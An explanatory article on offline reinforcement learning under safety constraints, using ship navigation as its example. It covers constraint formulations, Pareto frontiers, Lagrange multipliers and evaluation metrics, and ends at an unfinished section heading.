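# Trading reward against hard constraints in offline policy learning, and how to assess the result

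## What is offline policy learning, and what counts as a hard constraint?

Offline policy learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a decision rule, or policy, from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. Most of the literature calls it offline reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program tries an action, observes what follows and adjusts. An offline program can't do this because the record is complete before learning starts, so it has no way to test what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

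Engineers use offline learning where mistakes have serious consequences, and there they usually want the policy to respect a limit. For example, a car must not hit anything, and a drug dose must stay below the toxic level. Respecting such limits tends to reduce reward, because the policy that earns the most reward is often not the one that violates them least. The best achievable compromises between reward and violations form a curve called the Pareto frontier. Where that curve lies depends a good deal on how researchers define a limit, and they use several different definitions.

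### Learning to steer from recorded tracks

The Singapore Strait is one of the busiest waterways in the world. Ships follow one-way lanes, cross them to reach port, or steer between anchored vessels. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses the strait as a natural case for offline learning, because a program can't safely learn which manoeuvres end badly by trying them at random on real ships. It can learn instead from the position, speed and heading that ships broadcast over a radio system called AIS (automatic identification system). The dataset released with *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) contains about 141 million of these reports from 2024, covering more than 30,000 vessels in eight crowded parts of the strait.

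In the field's terms, a *state* is the ship's situation at one moment, including its position, speed and direction of travel, and what the vessels around it are doing. An *action* is what the ship does next, which Pham and colleagues define as the change in its position and heading over ten seconds. A *policy* gives the action to take in each state, or the probabilities of different actions. An *episode* is one passage, from the moment a vessel enters a region until it anchors there or leaves. In Pham and colleagues' training data, the average passage in the eastern traffic lanes lasts about 400 steps, or a little over an hour.

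Brahmanage and Kumar gave the ship a reward of 100 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. An episode's *reward return* is its total reward, and its *cost return* is its total cost. A policy's *value* is its expected reward return.

The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the logged data. Here it is a mixture of thousands of captains and pilots with their own habits, and nobody can write it down. A *critic* is a function, learned from the log, that takes a state and an action and predicts future reward, future cost, or whether a violation will occur.

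Cost is worth keeping separate from reward because a penalty subtracted from the reward evidently guarantees very little about how often the policy incurs that cost. Pham and colleagues included penalties for collisions and small clearances in their reward. Across four anchorage regions, their main offline learner reached its goal 2.6 to 8.1 percentage points more often than a policy that only imitated the recorded ships, but its collision rate stayed within 1.4 points of the imitator's. It collided in roughly 20 to 45 per cent of episodes, depending on the region.

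These collisions took place in a simulator, so the claim that trial and error is impossible applies only to real waters. A team with enough logs can build a simulated strait and let a program practise there, as Pham and colleagues did. But in the anchorage tests the surrounding ships replayed their recorded tracks whatever the learner did, and the benchmark does not validate any policy for use on a real vessel.

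### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to state the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the ship got there. Write π for a policy, τ for an episode, R(τ) for its reward return and C(τ) for its cost return. The task is then:

maximise E[R(τ)] over all policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

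E is the average over all episodes that π would produce, and κ is the *cost limit*. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses this form in DSRL, the standard benchmark for the field.

Many papers, including Brahmanage and Kumar's, multiply the reward and cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This makes the mathematics easier but changes what the constraint means. With γ at 0.99, a violation at the end of an hour-long passage of 360 steps counts less than 3 per cent as much as the same violation at the start. A ship owner would be unlikely to weigh them so differently, so it helps to check whether a paper discounts costs before interpreting its cost figures.

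### Distribution shift

A useful policy has to differ from the behaviour policy, so it reaches states and takes actions that are rare in the log or missing from it. This is *distribution shift*, the central difficulty of learning offline. The log's *coverage* is the extent to which it contains the states a new policy would reach and the actions it would take.

For actions, the problem arises when the learner searches for the one with the lowest future cost, as predicted by a critic. The logged data limit the critic's errors for actions that captains often took. But no captain has tried a hard turn across the oncoming lane at full speed, so the critic's prediction there is an extrapolation from other cases. Some extrapolations are too high and others too low, so searching for the lowest leads the learner towards the manoeuvres whose danger the critic underestimates most. *Safe Offline Reinforcement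 Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) warns of severe underestimation for this reason. The error also spreads, because the critic's target for one state includes its own prediction for the next. Offline, the learner can't try the turn, observe the collision and raise the predicted cost, as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The states a policy reaches move away from the recorded ones more gradually. Even a policy that copies the captains almost perfectly makes small errors, which put the ship in slightly unusual positions, where the policy makes larger errors. In one anchorage region, Pham and colleagues measured each ship's minimum distance from another hull during its passage. The median was 76 metres for the recorded ships and 8.5 metres for a policy trained only to imitate them, and that policy collided in 45 per cent of episodes.

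The usual remedy is to keep the new policy near the old one. Zheng and colleagues write this as a second constraint, D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε, where π_β is the behaviour policy, D measures how far apart two policies are, and ε is the small difference allowed. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(a|s)/π_β(a|s)). It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if π gives any probability to an action that π_β never takes, so a limit on it rules out such actions. Brahmanage and Kumar get a similar effect by training their critics only on actions that appear in the log.

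Staying close to the data limits how much the policy can improve and ties it to whatever the log contains, including bad habits. In the most congested fifth of the scenarios that Brahmanage and Kumar tested, the human captains had a close-quarters rate of 30 per cent. A policy that stays close at each step can also still drift over 400 steps, as the imitation result shows. An offline learner under a constraint therefore pursues reward, low cost and closeness to the data all at once, and Zheng and colleagues regard the balance among them as the main reason such training is unstable.

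### Four kinds of constraint

The constraint in the formula above is an average, and there are stricter things one could ask for. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven formulations. For present purposes four kinds are enough, and they run roughly from lenient to strict:

| Kind of constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | E[C(τ)] ≤ κ |
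| Limit on the probability of a bad episode | P(C(τ) > κ) ≤ δ |
| Limit on every episode's cost | P(C(τ) ≤ κ) = 1 |
| No violation at any step | P(cost is 0 at every step) = 1 |

P stands for probability, and δ is the largest acceptable share of bad episodes. The second row follows *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which counts an episode as bad if its total cost exceeds a threshold. Other work counts an episode as bad if it contains any violation. For instance, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers policies that stay inside a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

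A small example shows how far apart the four are. Suppose a policy produces only the following four episodes, each a quarter of the time, and every episode has five steps:

| Episode | Cost at each step | Cost return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| D | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |

Suppose κ is 1 and δ is 0.3. The average cost return is 0.75, which is below κ, so the policy passes the first test. Only D exceeds the limit, so the probability of a bad episode is 0.25. The policy therefore passes the second test but fails the third. It fails the fourth because C and D both incur cost. If a cost of 1 means a collision, the policy meets the standard constraint even though it has collisions on half of its voyages.

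For a given κ, a policy that passes the fourth test passes the other three, and one that passes the third passes the first two. Wachi and colleagues show that a tight enough average limit also implies a probability limit. If each violation costs 1, the chance of any violation in an episode cannot exceed the average number of violations per episode, so an average of 0.05 means that at most one episode in twenty contains a violation. But a low probability of violation does not guarantee a low average cost. A policy that commits no violations in 99 episodes out of 100 and 300 in the other has an average cost of 3.

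A limit on average damage can also allow wide variation between episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy problem. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and the agent may repeat it; going right ends the episode. One policy goes left exactly five times and then right, so it always does five units of damage. Another goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. It also averages five units of damage and five of reward, but a short calculation shows that it does more than five units of damage in about a third of episodes and more than fifteen in about one in twenty. Both policies satisfy a limit of five on average damage and earn the same average reward, so the standard problem does not favour the steadier one. The steadier policy must also keep track of the damage so far, because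 the agent's position alone does not show how many times it has gone left.

Setting κ to zero makes the first, third and fourth conditions the same, because costs are never negative and so an average of zero requires every episode to have zero cost. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states its hard constraint this way. This is correct in theory, but Zheng and colleagues point out that a learned critic hardly ever outputs exactly zero, so a literal test for zero rejects nearly all policies. Most methods that forbid every violation predict something other than total cost.

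The strictest kind of constraint also limits what a policy can do well before a violation occurs. A large ship cannot stop or turn quickly, so a collision becomes unavoidable well before the hulls touch. A *feasible state* is one from which at least one policy can avoid every future violation. Logs can make an infeasible state look safe. Xue and colleagues describe operators who halt a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The final state in such a log violates no constraint, but without the operator the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. A learner that sees only zero costs will classify that state as safe.

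How strict a constraint should be depends on the consequences of violating it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends strict constraints where a single violation is catastrophic (its examples include collisions and voltage limits in power systems) and looser ones where the rule expresses a preference or the system can recover. In the ship case, avoiding collisions calls for a strict constraint. The 555-metre rule looks better suited to a looser one, because experienced captains regularly break it in heavy traffic, and a ship that never broke it in a crowded anchorage might not reach its destination.

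### What papers mean by "safe"

The literature uses "safe" for most of this range. Brahmanage and Kumar call a policy safe when its average cost is within the limit, which is also how DSRL scores cost. Wachi and colleagues describe offline algorithms as safe during training because they never interact with the real system. That is true, but it has no bearing on what the finished policy will do. The meaning of "hard" varies almost as much. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) reserves it for guaranteed satisfaction and places probabilistic constraints one level below, while *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) applies it to a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe region.

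The difference matters when reading results because offline work has mostly used the more lenient constraints. None of the six offline algorithms that Wachi and colleagues tabulate forbids violations outright. Five limit average cost over an episode, and the sixth limits expected cost at each step.

From here on, *hard constraint* means that no violation occurs at any step of any episode. An *average-cost constraint* is the limit E[C(τ)] ≤ κ, which many papers call a soft constraint. We describe the two kinds in between instead of naming them, and wherever a policy is described as "safe", we state which of the four conditions it met.

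## What is the Pareto frontier between reward and constraint satisfaction?

Suppose a ship bound for a crowded anchorage has three possible routes. Policy A goes all the way round the anchored vessels, B weaves between the outer ones, and C cuts straight through. The ship earns more reward the sooner it arrives, and it incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends too close to another hull. To keep the arithmetic simple, each policy gives the same (invented) result on every voyage:

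| Policy | Reward return | Cost return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 5 |

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024, *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*). Here "better" means more reward or less cost. None of the three policies dominates another, because each earns more than the one before it and also costs more. There would be no reason to choose a fourth policy with reward 6 and cost 4, because B dominates it.

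The *Pareto frontier* is the set of achievable reward and cost pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. Its shape therefore depends on what counts as achievable, and in particular on whether a policy may choose at random.

### Mixing policies

The captain could toss a biased coin before each voyage, taking C with probability 0.8 and A otherwise. The expected cost is 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. B has the same cost but earns only 7, so this mixture of A and C dominates B, although neither does alone. Changing the coin's bias gives every point on the line from A to C, where reward = 4 + 1.2 × cost, and that line is the frontier.

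With an average-cost limit of 2, the best choice is to play C 40 per cent of the time, for a reward of 6.4. Six in ten voyages then have a cost of 0 and the other four have a cost of 5, so no voyage has a cost of 2.

This matters as soon as the limit applies to individual voyages. With a limit of 4, the four kinds of constraint give four different answers:

| Constraint | Best policy | Expected reward |
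|---|---|---|
| Average cost is at most 4 | C 80%, A 20% | 8.8 |
| At most 10% of episodes cost more than 4 | C 10%, B 90% | 7.3 |
| Every episode costs at most 4 | B always | 7 |
| No violation at any step | A always | 4 |

B is the right policy when every episode must stay within 4, even though choosing between A and C by coin toss does better on average.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes a similar distinction using *utility*, the value a person puts on an outcome. One can apply the utility function to the average outcome of many runs, or apply it to each run and then average the results. For a commuter with a flexible employer, early days make up for late ones, so the average outcome matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each day's outcome matters. The guide notes that reinforcement learning has mostly used the first approach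 and has barely studied the second. The usual reward–cost frontier takes the first approach, since both axes show expected values.

### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

In problems with many states, mixtures of policies also achieve returns between those of the individual policies. The proof uses *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure d(s,a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s during an episode. If that action has reward r(s,a) and cost c(s,a), the policy's expected reward return is the sum of d(s,a) r(s,a) over all states and actions, and its expected cost return is the sum of d(s,a) c(s,a). Both returns are linear in d, although they are complicated functions of the policy itself.

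Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure, because a ship can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. Once we write that condition down, the constrained problem becomes a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The classic treatment is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). The programme is to maximise Σ d(s,a) r(s,a), subject to:

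- Σ d(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ κ
- Σₐ d(s′,a) = μ(s′) + Σ d(s,a) P(s′|s,a) for every state s′
- d(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

Here μ(s′) is the probability that an episode starts in s′, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s. This version assumes every episode ends. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through the discounted version, in which later visits count for less, and *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses a separate table for each step of a fixed-length episode.

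The ship's only decision is at the fork where the routes part. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three routes. With a limit of 2, the programme is to maximise 4a + 7b + 10c subject to 4b + 5c ≤ 2 and a + b + c = 1, with a, b and c non-negative. The solution is a = 0.6, b = 0 and c = 0.4, as before. In a larger problem, dividing d(s,a) by the total number of visits to s gives the policy.

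The frontier is *concave* because reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. If we average the tables of any two policies with weights θ and 1 − θ, the result still meets the arrival condition, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's reward and cost lie on the straight line between those of the original two, so the frontier can't dip below a line that joins two achievable points. Each extra unit of permitted cost therefore raises the maximum reward by at most as much as the unit before it.

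*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the frontier for systems that run indefinitely and are measured by average cost per step. With finitely many states and actions, the frontier consists of flat pieces. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, and neighbouring corners differ in their action in exactly one state. Li and colleagues prove nearly the same for discounted problems and use it to trace the frontier. They solve one single-objective problem to find a first corner, then look for its neighbours by changing the action in one state at a time. With two objectives, straight lines between neighbouring corners complete the frontier.

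A policy needs to randomise in only one state to reach a point on one of those lines. More generally, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with M constraints, an optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one.

The right bias for the coin can differ from the weights in the blend. Suppose two policies differ in one state, and we want a blend with 40 per cent of the first policy's occupancy measure and 60 per cent of the second's. If the first spends 10 per cent of its time in that state and the second 20 per cent, Luo and Pappas's formula gives a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.25 for the first policy's action. The ship reaches its fork once per voyage whatever it does next, so both policies spend the same percentage of their time there, and the coin's bias equals the blend weight.

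The linear programme saves a great deal of work, because a problem with 100 states and 5 actions has 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies but only 500 unknowns in the programme. However, solving it requires the transition probabilities P, and an offline learner has only a log. The positions and speeds of real ships are also continuous. In most offline problems, therefore, nobody can compute the exact frontier, although it still defines the target.

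### What λ means

The slope of the ship's frontier is (10 − 4)/(5 − 0) = 1.2. This slope is the Lagrange multiplier λ, the extra reward gained by permitting one more unit of cost.

The usual way to find λ is to move the constraint into the objective. For a given λ ≥ 0, the learner maximises R − λ(C − κ), where R and C are the policy's expected reward and cost returns. With κ = 2, policy A scores 4 + 2λ and policy C scores 10 − 3λ, so a low λ favours policy C and a high λ favours policy A. The correct λ minimises the larger of the two scores. This λ is 1.2, where both scores equal 6.4, the same value that the linear programme gives. Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the two problems have the same optimal value under stated conditions.

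When the frontier has several pieces, λ depends on where the limit falls. Suppose another route had reward 9 and cost 2. The frontier would then rise to that point with a slope of 2.5 and continue to C with a slope of 1/3. A port that allowed a cost of 2 would get most of the benefit, and raising the limit to 5 would add one unit of reward. Beyond C the slope is zero, because no policy can use the extra allowance.

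Knowing λ is not enough to find the optimal policy. With the original three routes and λ = 1.2, routes A and C and every mixture of the two have the same score. A program that maximises R − 1.2C might therefore return A, which leaves part of the allowance unused, or C, which exceeds it. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the argument in general. A problem with a single reward function always has a deterministic optimal policy. So if every deterministic policy is suboptimal under the constraint, maximising reward minus λ times cost can't single out the right policy, even with the correct λ.

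### The gaps that deterministic policies leave

There are good reasons to refuse randomisation. According to the same post, a randomised policy is hard to explain or hold to account. The *Practical Guide* adds that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and that even a small chance of opening a dam's gates and emptying the reservoir is unacceptable, however good the average outcome looks.

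Without the coin, the ship's frontier rises in steps. The best reward is 4 for any limit below 4, 7 for limits from 4 up to but not including 5, and 10 for limits of 5 or more. With a limit of 3.9, the best single route is still A, which earns 4, while a mixture would earn 8.68. The post shows that in bad cases, the reward lost by requiring a deterministic policy can be as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst. It also proves that checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The linear programme does not help because the average of two deterministic policies is usually not deterministic.

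A policy that remembers past voyages can close some of the gap without randomizing. For example, the shipping company could schedule route C for two voyages in every five, which would give an average cost of 2 and an average reward of 6.4. Each of those two voyages would still have a cost of 5.

### Weights, limits and priorities

A designer has to specify which point on the frontier the learner should aim for. One way is to fix λ in advance and maximise the weighted sum R − λC. For the ship, this selects policy C if λ is below 1.2 and policy A if λ is above 1.2. It never selects policy B, which beats A only if λ is below 0.75 and beats C only if λ is above 3. The *Practical Guide* uses the term *convex hull* for the policies that some weighted sum can select, which here include A and C but not B.

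The effect of a weight also depends on the units. Li and colleagues warn that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even if its weight is small. If the ship's rewards are rescaled from 4, 7 and 10 to 40, 70 and 100, a penalty weight of 2 selects C instead of A, although the voyages haven't changed.

A limit avoids this by fixing κ and leaving the penalty per close approach open. It can also pick out points between the corners, as the limit of 2 did. A harbour authority is also more likely to have a view on how many close approaches are acceptable than on how much arrival time each one is worth. But the limit has to be attainable. If every route passed close to at least one vessel, no route would meet a limit of 0.

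The third option is a *lexicographic* order, which compares policies on cost first and uses reward only to break ties. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it in stages, first keeping the policies within a tolerance ε of the best on the most important objective, then choosing among those on the next objective. They stress that this differs in kind from maximising reward under a limit and needs no prior knowledge of how safe a policy can be. If the safest route had a cost of 1, a lexicographic learner would still return the highest-reward policy with that cost.

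But with no tolerance, a lexicographic order will give up any amount of reward for the smallest reduction in cost. A tolerance softens this, but somebody must again choose a number. For the ship, a tolerance of 2 on cost gives the same answer as a limit of 2. The approaches also overlap in practice. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts safety first but still defines an acceptable policy by a cost limit κ.

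### What a hard constraint leaves

A hard constraint allows only the zero-violation end of the frontier, which for the ship is route A, with a reward of 4. Mixing in route C doesn't help, because even a policy that takes it once in a thousand voyages, with an average cost of 0.005 and an average reward of 4.006, breaks the constraint on that one voyage.

Randomisation is unnecessary when κ is zero, because the linear programme then requires d(s,a) to be 0 for every action that carries a cost. An engineer who knew the transition probabilities could delete those actions, then keep deleting any action that might lead to a state with no actions left. The states that still have an action at the end are the feasible states. The remaining problem is an ordinary one with no cost limit, so it has a deterministic optimum. If a possible starting state has no actions left, no policy satisfies the constraint.

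Maximising a weighted sum, R − λC, can sometimes produce the same policy. In the ship example, any weight λ above 1.2 does, and in any problem with finitely many states and actions, some finite weight is large enough. But the designer can't know how large it must be without knowing how steep the frontier is near zero cost. With continuous actions, there may be no such weight. For example, if the best reward at cost C were 4 + √C, maximising the weighted sum would give a cost of 1/(4λ²), which approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it.

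### What "close to the frontier" can mean

Papers measure closeness to the frontier in several ways, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two policies. The most direct measure is the reward gap at a fixed limit κ, which is the frontier's reward at κ minus the policy's reward. It applies only to policies that stay within κ. When κ is 2, policy A has a gap of 2.4. Policy C earns more than 6.4, but it is excluded because it exceeds the limit.

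Most offline work under constraints reports something similar. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, follows the DSRL protocol, which compares normalised rewards and counts a policy as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1. The true frontier is unknown in these tasks, so papers compare methods with one another or with a stand-in, such as the dataset frontier that *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) computes from the logged trajectories.

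*Hypervolume* scores a whole set of policies at once. One first picks a reference point that is worse than every policy, say a reward of 0 and a cost of 6. Each policy dominates a rectangle between itself and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. For the ship, one can add it up along the cost axis:

| Range of cost | Best reward within that cost | Area |
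|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 4 (A) | 16 |
| 4 to 5 | 7 (B) | 7 |
| 5 to 6 | 10 (C) | 10 |
| Total | | 33 |

Hypervolume is popular because it is the only common measure that always gives a higher score to a set that dominates another, according to *LEMUR* (2026). It also allows a comparison when the true frontier is unknown. In *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023) trained policies on logs from a simulated running robot that trades speed against energy use. The policies that produced the data reached a hypervolume of about 5.79 million, while the offline learners reached 5.77 million from expert data and 5.76 million from noisier data.

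The choice of reference point strongly affects the score. With a reference cost of 6, A alone scores 24 and C alone scores 10. With a reference cost of 10, they score 40 and 50, so the ranking flips. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) warns that adding or removing one point can change the value wildly when there are many objectives. The ordinary calculation also ignores mixtures. B adds 3 of the 33 units, although a coin toss between A and C would make B redundant.

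A more basic problem is that hypervolume can rank a policy that violates a hard constraint above one that satisfies it. Suppose a new method produces a single policy with a reward of 12 and a cost of 1. Its hypervolume is 12 × (6 − 1) = 60, nearly double the score of A, B and C together, yet it violates the constraint on every voyage. A, the only policy that a hard constraint allows, scores 24. Hypervolume suits problems like the robot's, where any balance of speed and energy might reasonably suit some user. But it treats going from no violations to one the same as going from four to five.

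*Sparsity* measures how evenly a set of policies covers the frontier. It is the sum of the squared gaps between consecutive sorted values on each objective, divided by the number of policies minus one, and lower is better. For A, B and C, the reward gaps are 3 and 3 and the cost gaps are 4 and 1, so the sparsity is (9 + 9 + 16 + 1)/2 = 17.5. Without B it rises to 61. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends using sparsity and hypervolume together, and *LEMUR* notes that sparsity alone misleads because a set that has collapsed to one solution gets a low score, which looks favourable. Using both still doesn't solve the problem for the ship, because the lone policy with a cost of 1 has no gaps and looks better on both measures.

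If the frontier is known, one can measure the distance to it directly. The *ε-indicator* is the smallest number ε such that, for every point on the frontier, the learner has a policy that is at most ε worse on each objective. Suppose the frontier consists of points A, B and C, and a learner has found only A and B. Its closest match to C is B, which earns 3 less at a lower cost, so ε is 3. The *Practical Guide* prefers this measure to hypervolume because it bounds how much a user could lose. But it treats a shortfall of 3 in reward the same as an excess of 3 in cost, so a policy with a small ε may still break a hard constraint. The guide also lists known frontiers mainly for small test problems, and none for its simulated robots. Where the frontier is unknown, the COVID-19 study builds a substitute from the best policies across all its runs, so the distance shows only how far a method is from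 the best policies the study found.

For a hard constraint, the order of the checks matters more than the choice of formula. An evaluator must first discard every policy that violates the constraint. The remaining policies all have zero constraint cost and differ only in reward, so a policy's distance to the frontier is the gap between its reward and A's reward of 4.

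## Why do hard constraints cost reward when the data are fixed?

Hard constraints reduce reward partly because of the shape of the frontier. In the ship example, the best route without violations earns 4 and the best route overall earns 10, so a hard constraint lowers the reward by 6 units. More data would not reduce this loss, because it occurs even if the captain knows the strait perfectly.

Fixed data are a second source of lost reward, because an offline learner has to work out from the log which policies never violate the constraint, and it can't test its conclusions. If the log leaves it unclear whether route A is safe, the learner might take an even wider route that earns 3, which is one unit less than A. It might also misclassify an unsafe route as safe and choose it.

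### Errors in predicted cost

When a learner picks the policy with the highest predicted reward, only the order of the predictions matters. If its critic overestimates every reward by 3, the learner still makes the same choice. Cost is different because the learner compares it with a fixed number. Suppose κ is 10 and the critic underestimates every cost by 3:

| Policy | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost |
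|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 12 | 9 |
| Q | 16 | 8 | 5 |

The learner accepts P, because 9 is below 10, and chooses it over Q. In use, P exceeds the limit by 2. If the critic overestimates by 3 instead, the predictions are 15 and 11, so the learner rejects both policies and gives up the reward it could have earned with Q, which is within the limit.

Real errors differ from policy to policy, so they can change the ranking by reward too. But the resulting loss is bounded. If every reward prediction is within 1 of the truth, the chosen policy earns at most 2 less than the best one. With only a few deterministic policies to choose from, the loss from cost errors has no such bound. Overestimating a cost by 0.1 can rule out a policy that earns twice as much reward as the next best.

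A margin can protect against predictions that are too low. If they may be 3 too low, the learner can require a predicted cost of at most 7, which excludes P but also any policy whose true and predicted costs are both 9. *COptiDICE* (2022) uses such a margin by keeping an upper estimate of the cost, instead of the plain estimate, within the limit. The reward lost is roughly the margin times λ. For the ship with a limit of 2, a margin of 1 lowers the best expected reward from 6.4 to 5.2. Under a hard constraint, a margin on cost is impossible because no policy can have a cost below zero.

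Errors in estimated cost also tend to be underestimates, which is the dangerous direction. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 7 or 13 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 7 three times out of four, so the minimum averages 8.5. With ten such actions, the minimum is almost always 7. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two standard methods for this bias in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, comparing predicted costs with averages over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated costs. Gao and colleagues argue that this does more harm than the corresponding overestimate of reward, because it leads directly to unsafe actions. They studied online learning, where the agent visits the states it has misjudged,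 which it cannot do when the data are fixed.

There is some evidence to the contrary. When Brahmanage and Kumar stopped training their cost critic after 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the usual steps, violations rose only slightly. This may be because their critics learn only from logged actions. A partly trained critic also doesn't necessarily underestimate costs, so the experiment provides little evidence about the bias that Gao and colleagues measured.

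### Small risks accumulate

A hard constraint applies at every step, so a policy that rarely violates it at any one step can still violate it in most episodes. If each step independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Over a 400-step passage through the Singapore Strait, that chance is about 33 per cent.

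Keeping the risk for a 1,000-step episode at 1 per cent requires a risk per step of about 1 in 100,000. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds this allowance into the cost function. If δ is the acceptable share of episodes that contain an unsafe state, and an episode has T + 1 states, each unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state has a cost of −δ/(T + 1). If the expected total cost is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ, and so is the probability of meeting any unsafe state, whether or not the risks at different steps are independent.

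This can be far too strict. The earlier policy with 300 violations in one episode out of 100 meets a 1 per cent limit on bad episodes, but its average of 3 violations per episode is 300 times the allowance. With discounting at γ = 0.99 over 1,000 steps, the paper's formula for an exact guarantee shrinks the allowance per step by a further factor of more than 2,000. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds that favour limiting the probability directly, with a better trade-off between reward and safety. But Wachi and colleagues note that the direct problem is so hard that most work uses approximations.

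Risks this small are also hard to detect in a log. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) bounds the chance that an action in a given state leads to a next state that the learner has not yet identified as possible. The bound is S·log(S²HA/δ)/N, where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps, N is the number of times the data contain that action in that state, and δ is now the chance that the bound fails. With 100 states, 5 actions, 1,000 steps and δ at 1 per cent, bringing the bound below 1 in 100,000 takes about 220 million examples of each action in each state. This is a worst case, because the formula treats states as unrelated to one another. A ship's next position is much more predictable than that, but a learner that relies on the similarity between states is extrapolating again.

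### States that are lost before any violation

A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall and has no room to steer round it, it is already in an infeasible state, because it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. Under full braking, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. A log with ten steps per second would contain about 20 more steps of zero cost before the collision, because the car violates no constraint until then.

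*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls such states "irrecoverable" and assumes that a violation always follows within some fixed number of steps. If so, a perfect planner that looks that far ahead can avoid them. This car takes four seconds to stop, so looking four seconds ahead would be enough. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives a more extreme case, a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb.

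An offline learner must infer from the log how hard the car can brake. Suppose the recorded drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². A learner that considers only logged actions will conclude that the car needs 67 metres to stop, so it will start slowing down 27 metres earlier than necessary, which lowers its reward. If it extrapolates and assumes 8 m/s², it will conclude that 25 metres is enough, treat the car as safe when it is already too close to stop, and crash.

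Random outcomes make this harder, because under a hard constraint an action is unsafe if it has any probability of leading to a violation. The learner therefore needs to know which outcomes are possible, not just which are likely. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) explain that a learner never tries an action it wrongly thinks can lead to an unsafe state, though that action may be the best one, and that it will eventually end up in an unsafe state if it overlooks that an action can lead there.

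Shi and colleagues assume that the learner already knows every possible next state and one safe way through the whole episode. They need the second assumption because their learner is online and must stay safe from its first episode. An offline learner doesn't need to know a safe way through the episode during training. It still needs to know the possible next states, but a log contains only those that occurred.

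A policy may also reach an infeasible state through bad luck or an earlier mistake. No policy can satisfy the constraint from there, but some do much less damage than others. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of their training that deals with infeasible states, cost rose in all six tasks they tested, in one case from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit.

### Setting the cost limit to zero

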